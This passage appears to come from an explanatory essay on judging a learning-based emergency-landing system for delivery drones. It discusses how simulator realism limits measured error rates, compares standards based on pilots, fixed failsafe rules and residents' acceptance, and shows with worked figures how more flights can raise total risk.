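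How accurately a simulation measures a drone's error rate depends on how closely it matches the world. Suppose a drone always lands in the nearest field and never checks for people. If the simulator puts people in 1 field in 1,000, the drone's error rate in simulation will be 0.1%. If there are really people in 1 field in 100, its true error rate is 1%. Running the simulation a million times would only measure the 0.1% rate more precisely.

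Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing simulated flights with real ones and counting people at real sites. Events they haven't imagined are harder to correct for. If nobody thought of villagers camping on a sports field, the training data and the simulator won't include them, and the drone will get a perfect score. People who didn't build the drone, such as firefighters or residents, could write some of the test cases.

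### Choosing the standard

A drone with a measured error rate still needs a standard to meet. It could be required to choose as well as a pilot, to choose better than a fixed rule, or to be acceptable to the people it puts at risk.

Judging the drone against a pilot is difficult because there is little good evidence about how pilots choose in emergencies, and it isn't clear whether the drone should match an average pilot or an excellent one. Pilots also qualify on much less evidence than 3,000 emergencies. The part of the Navy's syllabus on these unprepared landings takes 36 flight hours. This may be reasonable, since examiners know a lot about how people's skills carry over to new situations. A learned system, by contrast, might avoid people only when they are on picnic blankets, a mistake a pilot would not make.

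A learned system is easier to compare with a fixed rule, because engineers can run both on the same emergencies. If the rule chooses badly 5% of the time and the learned system 2%, about 600 trials of each would have roughly an 80% chance of showing a clear difference, even if the two faced different emergencies. EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and for a delivery drone the existing alternative is usually a fixed failsafe.

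But a learned system can choose better than the fixed rule and still make things worse for the people below. If a town has two emergencies a year and the fixed rule chooses badly in 5% of them, the town has a bad landing every ten years on average. Suppose the learned system chooses badly in only 2% of emergencies, and the regulator therefore allows ten times as many flights. The town would then have twenty emergencies a year and a bad landing every two and a half years on average.

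The people at risk would notice this, and they might also object if most of the danger fell on one street. Their agreement matters for the same reasons it was worth asking them about the weights. But it isn't a reliable measure of safety. Residents may accept a dangerous system because nobody explained it to them, or reject a safe one after seeing a single frightening video.

The three standards suit different decisions. A drone that is already going to fly should use whichever software chooses better, even if a good pilot would choose better than both. The comparison with a pilot matters more for an air taxi, because the company could have put one on board. Whether and how often the drone should fly over a town depends most on what its residents can reasonably accept, and they could welcome the new software but still refuse the extra flights.
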